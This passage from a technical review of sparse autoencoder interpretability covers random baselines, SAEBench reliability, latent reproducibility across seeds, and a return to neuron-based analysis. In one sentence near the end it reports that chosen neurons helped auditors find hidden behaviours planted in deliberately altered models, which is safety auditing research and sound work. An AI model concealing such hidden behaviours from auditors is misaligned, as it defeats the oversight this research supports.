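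- With a *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine when a latent fires stay random. Only the thresholds and the dictionary learn.

The best restricted versions came close to ordinary autoencoders. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL, a test of editing facts about cities. But averages over three BatchTopK runs show that the probing and editing results come from different versions.

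| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

If a dictionary reaches a probing accuracy of 0.72 and random directions reach 0.69, the 0.72 is weak evidence that the dictionary contains the model's concepts. With tens of thousands of latents, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the test uses only the best one.

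Across three model layers and two designs, ordinary autoencoders did significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, and they explained significantly more variance in all 30. With three runs per version, the remaining probing and editing comparisons could easily have missed a real difference. The baseline results therefore don't prove that ordinary training learns nothing, or even that the two dictionaries are equally good.

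Some of the near-ties on editing are also weak evidence about random dictionaries in particular. In a later layer of Gemma and a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, ordinary autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, about the same as an intervention that does nothing, so a baseline could match them with almost no success at editing.

Soft-frozen directions can still learn a great deal during training. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a concept that was perpendicular to that starting point, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. As Korznikov and colleagues calculate, a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of matching a given concept closely, but a latent may not need a close match to pass the editing test, especially when the test can combine thousands of latents. The results from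 their stricter versions are harder to dismiss. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, the largest possible cosine with such a concept is about 0.31, yet the editing score fell only to 0.68.

Freezing the decoder is also an odd way to test probing and interpretability, because both depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder can still learn. Freezing the encoder is more informative. Probing accuracy was then well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretation, while an ordinary autoencoder averaged 0.90. Learning when latents should fire evidently matters for interpretability, even if learning their exact directions matters less.

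Frozen TopK autoencoders also scored close to ordinary ones on Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK succeeded with planted features only because the data was simple. This doesn't follow, because by their own argument the tests don't distinguish good directions from random ones. TopK could have found good directions on Gemma and still scored about the same as the frozen version.

### Random language models

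Another baseline randomizes the language model and trains the autoencoder normally. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that latents for random models were about as interpretable as those for trained models, across model sizes and layers. Other quality scores were also broadly similar. Since a random model has learned no concepts, such scores can't show that a latent represents something the model has learned.

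Text has structure even when a model's weights are random. The model still gives different tokens different vectors, so an autoencoder can find easily described latents that fire on one particular word. Bricken and colleagues' autoencoder found such latents in their model with shuffled weights.

According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the automated interpretation procedure. This explanation supports autoencoders more than it supports the score, because a procedure that mostly rewards latents for single words could miss a large difference between trained and random models.

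Subtracting a random baseline can also improve a score. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found that most of the existing scores they tested on image models failed to separate trained autoencoders from untrained ones. They match small groups of latents to labelled concepts, then subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. This corrects for the advantage a larger dictionary has from offering more latents to choose from.

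They also use pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird's belly changing from solid to striped, and check whether the matched latents switch on or off as they should. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better, but their latents often responded less accurately to these changes. Sentence pairs that differ only in tense would allow the same test for text.

### Which benchmark scores are reliable

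*SAEBench*, by Karvonen and colleagues, has become the standard suite for comparing autoencoders. It combines probing, automated interpretation and RAVEL with tests for absorption, removal of dangerous knowledge, and deletion of concepts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of its scores, including a newer probing test that uses 113 data sets instead of five.

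The first check was to score the same Gemma autoencoder five times with different random seeds. The table shows how far apart two autoencoders' scores must be, with one run each, before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

| Score | Average | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 data sets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
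| Probing with one latent, 5 data sets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

By this standard, the 0.03 probing gap between frozen and ordinary autoencoders would be too small to interpret from a single run of each. Korznikov and colleagues used the older test with five data sets, so their near-tie may partly reflect the test's low sensitivity.

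Chanin then scored four autoencoders repeatedly while they trained on 1.5 billion tokens. With 500 latents removed, the scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both got worse as training went on. Someone relying on them would conclude that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. With only ten latents removed, the setting Chanin treats as standard, the score for spurious correlation removal also fell for two of the four autoencoders.

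For the third check, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on the SynthSAEBench data and built artificial versions of the tests. If a score is valid, autoencoders that recover more planted features should rank higher on it.

- *Probing* generally passed. Its rank correlation with recovery was between 0.48 and 0.87 for features that the dictionaries had room to represent. But with 16 latents, nearly all the autoencoders had over 99% accuracy on single features, so the test could barely distinguish good dictionaries from mediocre ones.
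- *Targeted probe perturbation* had a correlation of −0.03 with ten latents removed, which is no better than chance.
- *Spurious correlation removal* had a correlation of 0.65 with ten latents removed and −0.64 with 500. Even with ten, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

Chanin recommends against using either of the two deletion scores. This removes the support that targeted probe perturbation gave for choosing a high L0, but it doesn't affect the experiments that varied L0 with known concepts.

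The newer probing test was the most reliable of the six. RAVEL also did well on repeatability, but Chanin couldn't check it against planted features because RAVEL needs a real language model that knows facts. Automated interpretation couldn't be checked this way either, because it needs real text. The artificial data may also differ from language in ways that matter. When Chanin altered the data, the correlation for spurious correlation removal with ten latents ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

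Even the better scores do not reliably detect the small differences that researchers usually want to measure. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder three times each. Only seven of 34 measurements separated the variants more clearly than chance would, and four of these measured reconstruction. The other three were RAVEL and the newer probing test with one and with five latents. On many of the remaining measurements, a different variant scored best in each of the three runs. If a paper trains each design only once, a slightly higher score could therefore easily be due to chance.

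### Do two runs find the same latents?

Chanin reports a 2025 finding by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose that autoencoders trained on the same model with different random seeds shared only about 30% of their latents. If sparsity determined the model's concepts, the autoencoders should have found the same latents. A latent labeled "sycophantic praise" in one dictionary may therefore have no close equivalent in another.

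Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million to study how agreement depends on the amount of data. They paired the latents one to one, once by encoder weights and once by dictionary directions. Under the strictest criterion, a latent counted as matched only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with both cosines above 0.7.

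| Autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B | Tokens | Same partner by both methods | Both cosines also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Having the same partner can be weak evidence that two latents represent the same concept. For example, one latent that responded to medical topics such as cancer was paired with a latent for mathematical expressions and code. In another pair, whose directions were much closer, the latents from both dictionaries responded to comparatives such as *more* and *than*.

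These figures don't measure agreement between independent runs, and they may be too favourable. In two of the three examples that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the paired latents have the same position among thousands in their dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both runs began with the same random directions. Korznikov and colleagues found that most of the improvement in one JumpReLU autoencoder's reconstruction happened early in training, when its directions had moved rather little. Some latents may therefore match because they started with the same direction.

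The autoencoders trained on little data often scored about as well as the reference. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse, and probing was sometimes better. Choosing unusually varied vectors instead of random ones improved automated interpretation in 79% of comparisons but tended to make reconstruction worse. Good scores therefore don't show that another run would find the same latents, and the best training data depends on the score used.

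Latents that differ between runs are not necessarily noise. According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary, a 2026 study by Gleb Gerasimov and others found that unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and prediction, and lie in small groups of dimensions that recur between runs. Two runs may thus recover the same plane but with different axes. This is the rotation problem on a smaller scale, and one would also expect it if a concept such as the days of the week forms a circle. For such concepts, a group of latents may be reproducible even though no single latent is.

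### Probes on real tasks

A dictionary could be useful without being unique or complete. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether a classifier built on latents beats ordinary logistic regression on the model's vectors. Chanin reports that the classifiers built on latents did worse when there were few labels, when some labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data. A sparse code might have helped in these conditions because a classifier with only a few meaningful inputs has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

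An interpretability team at Google DeepMind also found sparse autoencoders disappointing on a safety-related detection task, and announced in March 2025 that it was giving research on them lower priority. In SynthSAEBench, probes also outperformed sparse autoencoders when the right answers were known exactly, which suggests that unclear labels or badly chosen tasks don't fully explain the disappointing results.

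Both results concern concepts that already have labels. An autoencoder can still help people find a concept they hadn't thought to look for, though a probe may then detect it better. Classification accuracy doesn't measure this use, which has to be judged by counting the useful discoveries that people make with an autoencoder and would have missed without one.

### The case for using neurons instead

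The autumn 2026 work on neurons raises the possibility that a second network is unnecessary. Cammarata argues that researchers turned to methods such as sparse autoencoders because they misread a few famous examples. One was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks this neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

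Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that 99–100% were easy to interpret in a version with the same size and training data but later improvements to the architecture. This is good evidence that the architecture can make neurons look more mixed than necessary. It is weaker evidence about text models, where a neuron can respond to two subjects that share only a word, as the *John* neuron does.

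Tigges and colleagues argue that neurons in language models are sparse and that short descriptions predict when they fire. They tested sparsity on a *mixture-of-experts* model, which runs only some of its blocks of neurons for each token. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected blocks raised the prediction loss by 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this kind of test on 23 open models, allowing the same increase in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model down to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold. Larger models are thus cleaner by one measure and harder to read by another, because someone explaining a prediction has to account for the number of active neurons, not their share. Those shares are also far above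 the 8% in the original test, so that figure doesn't hold for language models in general.

Neurons have a clear advantage in repeatability because they are part of the language model. Two people studying the same model will always have the same set, regardless of random seed or choice of L0. Arora and colleagues have used neurons to trace how a model computes its output, without first replacing them with a learned dictionary.

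Anthropic's work compares neurons with trained tools in practice. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) chooses neurons by both what activates them and what they add to the output. Arad and colleagues found that the latent that best detects a concept is often useless for steering, and using both criteria addresses this problem.

The chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Doing worse than such classifiers is also the main practical weakness of autoencoder latents, though neurons need no extra training. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had deliberately altered, which is closer to the discovery that autoencoders are meant for.

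The wider claims are still disputed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) finds the work on neurons well thought through but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to those companies' unpublished architectures.
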